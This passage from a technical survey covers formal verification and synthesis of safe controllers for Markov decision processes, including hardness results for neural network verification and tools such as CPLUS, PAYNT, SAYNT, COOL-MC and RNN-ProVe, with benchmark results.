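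A small circuit for this policy would decide 3-SAT for all formulas with n variables. If every environment had an optimal policy computed by a polynomial-size circuit, NP would be contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length. Most complexity theorists doubt this containment, even though P/poly allows circuits that are arbitrarily hard to find.

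The same work also shows that some optimal policies must be large if PSPACE differs from NP^PP. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is polynomial and policy size is unlimited. If optimal policies were always small, an algorithm could guess one and check it in PP, which would put all of PSPACE inside NP^PP. The work also shows that if P equalled PSPACE, every such environment would have a small optimal policy that may use the history. An unconditional proof that large policies are sometimes necessary would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE.

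These arguments concern exactly optimal policies, but an operator might accept a slightly worse one. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) largely addresses this limitation by constructing a fixed family of compact MDPs in which no policy within a polynomial factor of the best has a succinct representation. According to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, this result assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly.

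Storing a whole policy lets an agent choose each action quickly, but the policy may take too much space. The agent can instead work out each action when it needs one, but choosing the next optimal action is NP-hard, and the agent has to do it at every step.

A compact certificate can make the check easier. For an MDP with listed states, one number per state is enough to prove a bound on what policies can achieve. For a compactly described MDP, a circuit can compute a number for each state, such as the expected reward from there. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* considers such circuits for MDPs where a program can quickly list the possible outcomes of each action. Deciding whether a circuit gives the correct values for some policy is then coNP-complete, which is probably easier than a PP-complete problem. Each state's value only has to agree with the values of its possible successors,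 so one state where they disagree is enough to show that the circuit is wrong, without counting runs. However, some small policies probably have no small circuit for their values.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of nodes, is also a program of this kind. In a ReLU network, each hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each decision takes little computation: about a million multiplications for a network with a million weights. On yes/no inputs, such networks can simulate Boolean circuits gate by gate, so the hardness results for circuit policies apply to them too.

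Some safety requirements concern single decisions rather than whole runs. For example, a network that controls a valve should never open it when the pressure is high. Checking this means proving that the network keeps the valve closed for every high-pressure input, and there may be infinitely many such inputs.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction turns a formula into a network. For the three-clause formula, write R(t) for the larger of t and 0, and let the network compute

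|x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − R(1 − x₁ − x₂) − R(x₁ − x₃) − R(x₂ + x₃ − 1).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes, so the hidden layer has nine nodes. For inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 3/2, and they reach 3/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Each R term then subtracts 1 if its clause is false. The output therefore reaches 3/2 only at the two satisfying assignments, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). If the network opens the valve when its output is at least 3/2, some input opens the valve if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

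An input that opens the valve proves the network unsafe, but it counts as an NP witness only if it has a short description. Sälzer and Lange note that Katz and colleagues overlooked this requirement in an earlier proof, and they repair the proof by guessing which ReLU nodes have a positive sum. Once the guess is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find an input with a short description. With nine ReLU nodes there are at most 512 guesses to try, and for any fixed number of ReLU nodes the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

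The engineer usually wants to prove the opposite, that the valve never opens. Deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete. One input that opens the valve disproves it, but there is no known form of short proof that works for every safe network.

Restricting the network's shape gives only limited help. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where it is linear, and a program can check them one by one. With one hidden layer of 100 nodes, there are at most 166,751 regions for three inputs, but there can be more than 10^20 for 20 inputs. The paper proves that this enumeration is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but the 3-SAT algorithms of Anthropic and OpenAI described in the first section have since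 refuted that hypothesis. The paper's proof that the problem is hard for the class W[1] doesn't rely on the hypothesis, so it is still unlikely that the number of inputs can be kept out of the exponent.

Even very narrow networks can be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four nodes in each layer. The input's base-4 digits encode an assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers read them one at a time. Part of the network detects inputs that are not close to a valid code. With one node per layer, the problem takes polynomial time, while widths two and three remain open. If the inputs are limited to valid codes, verification is NP-complete even at width three, and deciding whether more than half of the codes give a particular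 output is PP-complete.

These constructions use carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that some hard cases remain after a little random noise is added to the weights. The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. In the resulting networks, the highest outputs in the two cases differ by an amount proportional to the number of clauses. Noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 on every weight almost never closes this gap. An exact verifier that ran in expected polynomial time on every network after such noise would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Soltanalian adds that the theorem concerns the worst networks an adversary could choose, and doesn't show that typical trained networks are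 hard to verify.

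## Finding a policy by proposing candidates and checking them

A program that lists all controllers in order of size eventually finds a safe one if some policy's safety probability is strictly above the threshold, but it rarely reaches controllers with more than a few nodes. Most tools therefore get candidates from a faster but fallible method, such as a planner that samples possible futures, an optimisation routine or a language model. An exact checker then builds the candidate's Markov chain and computes its safety probability. If the candidate fails, the tool uses the failure to choose the next one.

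Such a method is sound if every policy it approves is safe enough, and complete if it finds a safe policy whenever one exists. Soundness depends only on the checker and the model of the environment, so guessing candidates at random would not make the method unsound. Completeness depends on the source of the candidates, which must eventually propose a safe policy if one exists. Methods with faster sources are usually incomplete, or complete only under certain conditions.

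### Learning a controller from a sampling planner

CPLUS, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, takes its candidates from an online planner called DESPOT. An online planner receives the history so far, simulates possible continuations and returns one action. DESPOT arranges its samples in a sparse tree, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief in the tree, and expands the most promising parts. This works in large environments, but because DESPOT computes one action at a time, there is no complete policy to check in advance, and the agent has to wait for each action while it is running.

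CPLUS turns these answers into a finite-state controller:

1. A learner asks the planner for its actions after a number of short histories and records them in a table.
2. It builds a controller by merging histories after which the planner acts alike.
3. The model checker Storm computes the controller's safety probability. If this exceeds α, CPLUS returns the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm returns a set of bad paths with a total probability above 1 − α, and CPLUS looks along them for a point where the planner would have acted differently.
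5. If there is such a point, CPLUS extends the table and returns to step 2. If not, it reports failure.

The learner is a variant of L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite automaton by asking questions. Each row of the table stands for the observations so far, and each column for observations that might come next. Each entry lists the actions the planner would take during the column's observations. Rows with identical entries become a single controller node. The planner relies on random samples, so CPLUS stores every answer to ensure that the same history always leads to the same action.

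For the robot on the four-by-three grid with α = 0.7, the first table produces a one-node controller that always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and this path has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. That is more than the permitted 0.3, so the path is a complete counterexample by itself. The planner would have moved up after the third step. CPLUS adds a column of three observations, which separates histories that looked alike before. The planner's next three actions are right, right, right at the start and right, right, up one step later, so the two histories need different nodes. Completing the table gives the four-node controller with safety probability 0.729, and CPLUS returns it.

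If the planner's own policy is safe enough, step 4 always finds a disagreement. If the planner chose the same action as the controller at every step along the bad paths, its policy would produce those paths with the same probabilities, and so would have an accident with probability above 1 − α. When CPLUS reports failure, this means that the planner's policy is not safe enough, though another policy may be.

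CPLUS is guaranteed to stop and return a safe controller if the planner's answers amount to a finite-state policy with a safety probability above α. Each disagreement reveals a difference between histories that the table had missed, and a finite-state policy has only finitely many such differences. A safe finite-state policy exists whenever any policy exceeds α, but the planner may not follow one. If its policy needs infinitely many nodes, the table may grow forever. CPLUS can also succeed before it has learned the planner's whole policy, since a partly learned controller may already pass the check.

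CPLUS also relies on a discount factor close to 1, because DESPOT maximises discounted rewards, which barely penalise late accidents. With a factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 1 for an accident, a certain accident after 200 steps counts for only about 0.000035. Chakraborty and colleagues state their guarantee for a suitable factor, but how close to 1 it must be depends on the policy the planner follows, and no single factor suits every policy. The experiments used 0.95 throughout, without an estimate of the resulting error for each benchmark. Storm checks the undiscounted probability, so a badly chosen factor can make CPLUS fail but can't make it return an unsafe controller.

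### Results for CPLUS

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's method of exploring beliefs. They also ran CPLUS with Storm's precomputed policy in place of DESPOT. CPLUS and PAYNT had ten minutes for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | States | α | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm's policy | PAYNT | Best value found by Storm |
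| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallway | 16 | 0.99 | 25 nodes, 78 s | 24 nodes, 49 s | 5 nodes, 1.4 s | 1.00 |
| Larger hallway | 24 | 0.99 | 20 nodes, 69 s | 20 nodes, 43 s | none | 1.00 |
| 50-step hallway | 154 | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | none | 1.00 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | none | 0.85 |
| Duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | none | 0.56 |
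| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 0.5 | none | none | none | 0.51 |
| Collecting rocks | 332 | 0.5 | 12 nodes, 33 s | 26 nodes, 16 s | 1 node, 0.05 s | 1.00 |

In the hallway problems, a robot that can't tell the cells apart has to reach a particular place. CPLUS can't handle goals without a time limit, so the robot was given 100 steps, and arriving late counts as a safety violation. A controller that reaches the goal within the limit also solves the problem without one. In the 50-step hallway, the robot has to move right 50 times and then down. This rule is simple, but the controller needs many nodes to count the steps. CPLUS found a working controller in two rounds, while PAYNT found none.

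In the card games, one card is missing from the deck or appears twice. The agent draws cards at random and has to guess that card within a limited number of steps. The agent needs memory to do this, and PAYNT found no controller for the larger decks.

PAYNT is much faster when a tiny controller is enough. Chakraborty and colleagues generated 20 random grids, five of each size, in which a tenth of the cells were holes and all safe cells looked the same. At α = 0.5, CPLUS succeeded on all five 5×5 grids, two of the 10×10, one of the 15×15 and none of the 20×20. PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 with a single-node controller, in about a hundredth of a second each. At α = 0.2, both tools solved every grid. Storm's belief exploration reported a value of 0 for every size, even after listing millions of beliefs.

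Where CPLUS succeeded and PAYNT failed, Storm's exploration had also found a policy above the threshold, often within seconds. CPLUS added a compact controller with a verified safety probability. For the five-card game with a missing card, Storm's policy covered 919 beliefs, and CPLUS reduced it to 47 nodes. Its controllers can still be larger than necessary, because it also learns planner choices that safety doesn't require. It slows down when there are many observations, since its table must cover each of them after every history. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using it alongside other tools.

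### Discarding whole families of controllers

PAYNT checks families of controllers together. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes the two ways PAYNT discards many candidates with one check.

One way is to relax the problem. PAYNT takes the family of all controllers with k nodes and builds an MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a node, so the MDP's policies may use the hidden state. Every controller in the family is one of these policies, so none can do better than the MDP's optimum. If the optimum is below the threshold, PAYNT discards the whole family. If the optimal policy makes the same choice in all states that look alike, it is itself a controller, and no other in the family is better. Otherwise, PAYNT splits the family at an observation where the choices conflict. Two of the new families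 each fix one of the conflicting choices, and a third contains the remaining options.

For the shutdown machine and controllers with one node, the relaxed optimum is 1, because the MDP allows A in state 1 and B in state 2. These choices conflict, so PAYNT splits the family into "always A" and "always B". Both have a safety probability of 0, which rules out one-node controllers at α = 0.5. With two nodes, each node has four options while the display shows "running" (press A or B, then stay or switch), which gives 16 controllers. Eight of them press B first, and a single check discards all eight because the optimum is 0.

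PAYNT can also use one failed controller to rule out others. It searches greedily for a counterexample, a small part of the controller's Markov chain that is enough to explain the failure. To test a part, it assumes that every run leaving it continues as well as the relaxed MDP allows. If the result is still below the threshold, every controller that makes the same choices within that part fails too. Suppose a controller consists of ten choices with eight options each, and the failing part involves only three of those choices. One check then rules out 8⁷, or about two million, controllers. On a grid with 900 states, relaxation alone found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, while combining it with counterexamples found one in 3 seconds.

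When a family is exhausted, PAYNT adds memory only for the observation where the conflict seems to matter most. It also tries to remove duplicate controllers that differ only in the names of their nodes, since they behave identically. Another shortcut removes options that the relaxed optimum doesn't use. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that these shortcuts are essential for some large models but can discard the best controller. In a model of a vehicle that must refuel, the default search reached a success probability of 0.63, while a different search over two-node controllers reached 0.67. Exhausting a family therefore proves that it contains no good enough controller only if the search used no shortcut that could discard one.

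The belief-based method in Storm, by contrast, explores beliefs up to some depth and assumes that the agent follows a simple fixed controller afterwards, so it does badly when that controller is poor. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods in a tool called SAYNT. PAYNT supplies the controller that takes over where the exploration stops. Checking this controller once gives a success probability for each pair of state and controller node, and averaging these gives a value for any belief. PAYNT also uses Storm's policy to choose which actions to try first and to estimate how much memory each observation may need.

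One small example has about 20 billion candidate controllers with three nodes. PAYNT needed 545 checks to cover them all, an average of about 37 million controllers per check. It found the best one after 105 checks and used the other 440 to prove that no three-node controller was better. With Storm's policy as a guide, it found the best controller after 23 checks, and the total number of checks fell to about a tenth.

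The benchmarks below had a limit of 15 minutes. The last column gives a bound that holds for every policy.

| Benchmark | Aim | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Bound on the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone-8-2 | high probability | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 | at most 0.99 |
| Refuel-20 | high probability | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | at most 0.99 |
| Lanes+ | few steps | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | at least 4,805 |
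| Rocks-12 | low cost | 42 | 20 | 20 | at least 17.8 |

SAYNT returns both a small controller from the policy search and a larger one from the belief exploration. For Lanes+, the larger one needs 4,805 steps and has about 8,100 table entries, while the small one needs 6,591 steps and has 34 entries. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Lanes+ as an artificial benchmark that is hard for either method alone, so the improvement there is larger than usual, and on several other models it was below 10%.

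### Searching over probabilities

A program can't list every controller that randomises, because the probabilities vary continuously. Junges and colleagues treated these probabilities as parameters of a Markov chain and tested two optimisation methods. Particle swarm optimisation checks many parameter settings at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. The other method replaces products of unknowns with convex approximations around the current guess, solves the simpler problem and repeats. Either can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. An exact check of the final setting keeps the result sound.

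More memory makes this search harder. On a grid with 17 states, the task was to reach a target with an expected cost of at most 4.15, close to the best known cost of 4.13. With two nodes and 15 parameters, the two methods took 7 and 11 seconds. With eight nodes and 255 parameters, the swarm found nothing in 30 minutes, while the convex method took 700 seconds. In a maze, the convex method always ran out of time, but the swarm met the hardest cost limit with a four-node controller in 93 seconds. When the nodes could only act as a counter, staying at the current node or moving to the next, the number of parameters fell from 219 to 81 and the search took 7 seconds.

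Junges and colleagues used a technique called parameter lifting to discard many settings at once. It gives each parameter a range and lets each state use its own value from that range, even where states should share one, which produces an MDP. Only the ends of each range matter because the transition probabilities are linear in each parameter. The MDP's optimum is an upper bound for all settings in those ranges.

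For a memoryless agent on the shutdown machine, let p be the probability of pressing A, and suppose that p lies between l and u. The most favourable choice is u in state 1 and l in state 2, so every policy in the range has a safety probability of at most

9u(1 − l)/(10 − u).

Over the whole range of p, from 0 to 1, this bound is 1 and rules out nothing. If we divide the range into ten equal intervals, the largest bound is about 0.287, for p between 0.5 and 0.6. Ten checks therefore prove that none of the infinitely many memoryless policies reaches α = 0.3. Ruling out α = 0.24, just above the true maximum, would require intervals narrower than about 0.006 near that maximum. The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of parameters, since ten intervals for each of 15 parameters give 10¹⁵ combinations.

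In one benchmark, parameter lifting took a second to prove that no eight-node controller has a cost below 10.5, but that case was easy because even an agent that sees the state can't do better. For the maze, it failed to prove within 30 minutes that no two-node controller has a cost below 5, although another tool had already shown that no policy of any kind has a cost below 5.11.

### Language models that write the weights

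A language model can also propose the candidates. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write all the weights of small neural networks as numbers, without training the networks. The prompt contained the environment's code, the requirement and the shape of the network. Some rules are easy to write as weights. If f is a whole number of fuel units and R is again the ReLU function, then R(f − 3) − R(f − 4) is 1 when there are at least four units and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU nodes can therefore test the fuel level, and further nodes can combine such tests.

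The language model could then correct its network in two stages. In the first, it received states where the network's action was not optimal, according to a list computed by Storm. In the second, Storm calculated the probability that the policy met the requirement. If this probability was too low, the language model received it along with a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run. Unlike the counterexamples in CPLUS, this feedback didn't identify which decisions were at fault.

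The three environments were a slippery frozen lake, a taxi that has to refuel between jobs, and a simplified stock market. Each language model had three runs in each environment, 18 in total. In every run, the first network already achieved the highest possible probability, which is 0.822 on the lake and 1 in the other two, so neither correction stage was needed to reach it. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of all states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes didn't affect what happened from the starting state.

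Six runs added the safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi never carries a passenger while it has fewer than four units of fuel. All six ended with a network that met the requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network met it despite choosing an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The first stage of correction raised this share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored it to 1. A single wrong action can make a policy fail if every execution passes through the state where it is taken, so the share of optimal actions is a poor substitute for checking the policy.

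A check also covers only the task it was given. When Gross tested the six taxi networks from the first experiment on three jobs instead of two, four completed all three with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two that failed had passed the check for two jobs because that check stopped before reaching the states where they went wrong.

The experiments were small. The environments had at most 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 nodes. Even at this size, 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a weight matrix had a few rows too many or too few. The language models may also have seen the public benchmarks during training. Because the agent saw the whole state, Storm could compute the best achievable probability directly, which settled whether a good enough policy exists before the language model wrote anything. If no network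 meets the requirement within the permitted rounds, the method returns the best one with its computed probability, so the user still has to compare that number with the threshold.

### What a failed search shows

A search can fail because no safe policy exists, because the class it covers contains none, or because it missed one. In two of the card games, CPLUS and PAYNT found no controller at α = 0.5, although a good enough policy exists in one of them. That game has five cards and a duplicate, and Storm found a policy that succeeds with probability 0.51. The other game has seven cards, one of them missing, and the agent has no fixed time limit but may have to guess at any step. All the cards the agent hasn't seen are equally likely to be the missing one, so there are only finitely many beliefs. Storm listed 1,020 of them and solved the resulting MDP, which gives a best possible value of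 0.47, so no policy reaches 0.5.

An exhaustive search that finds no safe policy proves only that there is none in the class it searched. For example, ruling out one-node controllers for the shutdown machine at α = 0.5 doesn't rule out two-node controllers.

Proving that no policy is good enough requires an upper bound on how well any policy can do, and a search for controllers doesn't produce one. Andriushchenko and colleagues took such bounds from a separate method. For Lanes+, the bound equals the result of the best controller, so no policy needs fewer steps. For Refuel-20, the best controller succeeds with probability 0.24 and the bound is 0.99, so it is unknown whether any policy can meet a threshold between them. Because the task in Refuel-20 is to reach a goal, computing for longer is not guaranteed in general to close the gap.

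## Checking a trained neural network policy

Training is another source of candidate policies. In reinforcement learning, a program lets an agent act in a simulated environment thousands of times and adjusts the weights of a neural network so that actions with good results become more likely. The developer then has one policy and wants to know whether it is safe. This seems easier than deciding whether any safe policy exists, because a trained network is a fixed policy, and checking a fixed policy usually takes polynomial time.

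### Five premises

The argument assumes that the network and its environment have the form that the polynomial-time check requires. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The developer has a model of the environment, and the model is correct.
2. A program can list all the states that the agent can reach.
3. The policy has finite memory.
4. The policy no longer learns.
5. The developer has stated the safety requirement formally, and the formula means what the developer intends.

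The check can't finish if there are too many states to list or the memory is infinite. It is more dangerous if the model is wrong, the agent keeps learning, or the requirement is badly stated, because the check then finishes and may approve an unsafe agent.

### Building the chain from a network

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced an open-source tool of that name, which connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user supplies the network, a formal property and a model of the environment written as variables and rules. The tool then works as follows:

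1. It starts a list with the initial state.
2. It takes a state from the list, feeds the state's features (such as the weekday and the stock level) into the network and picks the action with the highest output.
3. It works out the possible next states under that action, with their probabilities, and adds any new ones to the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no unexplored states remain, skipping those that can't affect the property.
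5. Storm computes the probability that the resulting Markov chain satisfies the property.

COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture doesn't matter. Gross explains that if the network picks an action that isn't available in the current state, the tool takes the first available one in alphabetical order. Storm checks the network together with this rule, so the deployed agent has to follow the rule too.

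Proving that a network has a property for all possible inputs is NP-hard in the worst case. COOL-MC avoids this problem by evaluating the network on a finite list of inputs, one at a time. In the platelet-ordering study described below, the input variables allow about 12 billion combinations of values, but the agent can reach only 5,209 states. The network's behavior in any other state doesn't affect the result, so the result doesn't cover an agent that starts in one.

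The number of states needed to check a policy depends on the property. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) needed 12 states to check whether a taxi network completes one job, and 206 for two jobs.

How much fixing the policy reduces the number of states to check also depends on whether the policy randomises. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) studied networks that give every action a positive probability. Such a network reaches every state that any policy can reach, so fixing the policy removes no states. The check must also evaluate the policy at least once for each state. For a road-crossing game with 496 states, the whole check took 4 seconds with an ordinary network and 84 seconds with a simulated quantum circuit.

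### Three applications

Three studies applied COOL-MC to practical problems. *COOL-MC* (2026) deals with a Dutch regional blood bank that orders platelets, which keep for only a few days. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, considers three bridges that share a maintenance budget over 20 years. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, uses a model of intensive care in which the agent chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

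| | Platelets | Bridges | Sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States in the full MDP | 1,684,220 | 156,579 | 717 |
| States in the policy's chain | 5,209 | 27,856 | 717 |
| Transitions in the full MDP | 20,369,593 | 50,915,203 | 112,821 |
| Transitions in the policy's chain | 41,987 | 227,468 | 35,045 |
| Result for the trained policy | 2.9% risk of running out | 3.55% risk of a bridge failing | 87.51% survival |
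| Best result of any policy | about 3·10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 87.51% |

The platelet network keeps the stock within a narrow range, so its chain has only 0.3% of the MDP's states. The platelet risk is for 200 steps, or 100 days, because each day takes two steps in the model. For the bridges, most of the reduction is in transitions, because the agent can choose among up to 63 combinations of repairs each year and the chain keeps only one for each state. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds. The sepsis chain has as many states as the MDP because patients can reach every condition in the model under the trained policy.

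In all three studies the agent sees the state, so finding the best policy also takes polynomial time, and Storm found it. Checking the trained policy was easier only because its chain was smaller. That difference in size can still determine whether a computation is possible. In 2022, Gross and colleagues tested an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10×10 grid. The MDP, with 119 million transitions, was too large for their laptop's memory, but the policy's chain, with 29 million, fit. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took 4.

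The proven gap between checking and planning is widest when the agent can't see the state and needs memory. COOL-MC supports only memoryless policies, unless the designer adds the relevant history to the state. The studies therefore don't test the argument where the gap is widest.

### Models that are wrong

Gross stresses that most of the deterioration rates in the bridge model are invented. The model also assumes that the agent knows each bridge's exact condition, although inspectors may rate the same component several points apart on a ten-point scale. Including such errors would not make the check harder, but it would require data on how often inspectors are wrong, and such data rarely exist.

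The sepsis model is based on about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, and treatment may have changed since. The trained network reached the highest survival probability possible in this model. But Gross found that in 93.4% of the states, the fluid dose from the previous four hours influenced the network's choice more than any other input, including every measure of the patient's condition. The network may have learned just to continue or adjust the last dose. Checking the survival probability could not reveal this weakness, because this shortcut still achieves the highest probability in the model.

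A developer who knows each probability only roughly can specify a range instead of a number, and the checker computes the worst case over all the ranges. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for such models, called interval MDPs. If button A on the shutdown machine works with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, the controller "press A once, then B" is safe with probability at least 0.8. Using ranges protects against imprecise numbers but not against a transition that the developer left out.

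### Requirements that miss the point

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this becomes "always (busy implies not inside)". If the developer misplaces a bracket and writes "(always busy) implies not inside", a checker would still accept the formula, even though it allows the robot to enter a busy room whenever the room will be free later.

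A correct formula can also leave out something that matters. The bridge requirement covers 20 years, so a bridge that is about to collapse in year 21 doesn't violate it. To test whether the network exploits this, Gross changed its input so that the current year always appeared to be one of the last four. The probability of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. The network had apparently learned to maintain the bridges less thoroughly near the end of the period.

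Even a correct result is easy to misread. For the platelets, the probability that the stock stays at five units or more until it suddenly runs out is 1.5%. *COOL-MC* concludes that about half of all stockouts come without warning and that the rest follow a period of low stock. But the formula excludes every run in which the stock was ever below five, even if it had fully recovered long before it ran out, so more than half of the stockouts may come without warning.

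### Agents that keep learning

If the agent keeps learning after the check, its weights change and the result no longer applies. Small changes can have large effects. In the experiments with weights written by language models, one correction made a taxi network choose optimal actions more often but also made it fail its requirement.

The practical way to check a network that keeps learning is to freeze it, check every new version and deploy only those that pass. For a problem the size of the bridge network, a check takes less than a minute, so a developer could do this every day. In theory, a checker could instead treat the weights as part of the policy's memory and the learning rule as the table that selects the next memory node, but a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings.

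### Continuous states

COOL-MC fails when there are too many states. For the agent that avoids obstacles, enlarging the grid to 12×12 produced a chain with 2,985,984 states. Building the chain took 110 minutes, and the check then failed.

When the state includes real numbers, such as a position or a speed, there may be no finite list at all. Rounding these numbers to a grid makes the list finite, but the result then applies to the rounded model. Control theory offers an alternative, the barrier certificate, which bounds the accident probability without listing states. Let x′ be the random next state when the policy π acts in state x. A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

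- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in Bad;
- E[B(x′) | x, π(x)] ≤ B(x) for every x outside Bad, where E is the expected value.

The probability of ever entering Bad from the initial state x₀ is then at most B(x₀). If each run stops when it enters Bad, the expected value of B never rises, so after k steps it is still at most B(x₀). Let q be the probability that the run has entered Bad by then. The expected value is at least q, because B is at least 1 in Bad and never negative. So q ≤ B(x₀) for every k. On a finite chain, B is essentially the certificate of Chatterjee and colleagues, which has one number for each state. Here a formula gives the value of B for infinitely many states.

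Suppose a vehicle follows a line, and each step under its trained policy multiplies its distance x from the line by a random factor spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.4. It starts 1 metre away, and a distance of 10 metres or more is an accident. The average factor is 0.95, so B(x) = x/10 is a valid certificate and proves an accident probability of at most 0.1. The average of the squared factor is 0.97, so B(x) = (x/10)² is also valid and lowers the bound to 0.01, which means the policy is safe with probability at least 0.99. The average of the cubed factor is about 1.05, so B(x) = (x/10)³ fails the third condition. It is therefore not a certificate, but its failure doesn't make the policy less safe.

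In some systems, disturbances are large enough to make an accident certain eventually, so no useful bound exists for unlimited time. The third condition can then allow an increase of c per step, which gives a bound of B(x₀) + c·H for the first H steps.

In the vehicle example, a simple formula describes the policy's effect. With a real network, the third condition contains the network's output and must hold for every x, so the developer again has to prove a property of the network for infinitely many inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes this point about certificates that are themselves neural networks. Training may produce a plausible B, but proving that it satisfies the conditions is a separate verification problem.

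### Networks with memory

Many agents that can't see the full state use a recurrent network, whose memory is a vector of numbers. At each step, the network computes a new vector from the old one and the current observation, and the action depends on the new vector. This vector replaces a controller's memory node, but it may never repeat. Suppose the memory is a single number h, the observation z is 0 or 1, and the update is h′ = (h + z)/3. Starting from h = 0, different observation sequences of the same length lead to different values of h, so 50 steps can produce 2^50 values. Because this number grows without limit as steps are added, the pairs of states and memory vectors no longer form a finite chain.

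With exact arithmetic, no algorithm can check every recurrent network policy. A recurrent network can store the working memory of any computer program in its vector, much as the undecidability proof for planning stored a row of digits in a probability. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate every program. A network could therefore run a program and press a fatal button if the program ever stops, so an algorithm that could check every such network would solve the halting problem. Real computers round their numbers, which makes the set of vectors finite, but a vector of twelve 32-bit numbers still has about 10^115 possible values.

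One way around this is to extract a finite-state controller from the network and check the controller instead. CPLUS, for example, could use a recurrent network, since it needs only a source that returns an action for each history. The result applies to the extracted controller, so the developer has to deploy that in place of the network. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of abstract states needed by earlier extraction methods grows exponentially with the length of the memory vector.

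Their own method, RNN-ProVe, keeps the network and settles for a smaller question. Suppose a robot is next to an obstacle. Its memory vector depends on how it got there, and some vectors may make it drive into the obstacle. RNN-ProVe estimates what share of the possible vectors do so:

1. During training, it records which memory vectors occur in which states.
2. It trains a classifier on these records to recognise whether a vector is possible in a given state.
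3. For the state in question, it draws vectors at random and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each accepted vector and reports the share that leads to the bad action.

The classifier matters because most random vectors correspond to no history. In the experiments, robots crossed grids with obstacles, and the bad action was one that led to a collision. The table compares RNN-ProVe, using a million random vectors, with a slow exact calculation that uses the same classifier, and with sampling that accepts every vector. Its figures are averages over ten trained policies.

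| Grid | Numbers in memory | Exact calculation | RNN-ProVe | Without the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16×16 | 12 | none in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

RNN-ProVe also handled teams of robots that have to push a box together, which the exact method doesn't support. The worst robot failed to push for 1.18% of the accepted vectors on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid.

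### What the statistical bound covers

The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true value. To estimate a share to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to draw

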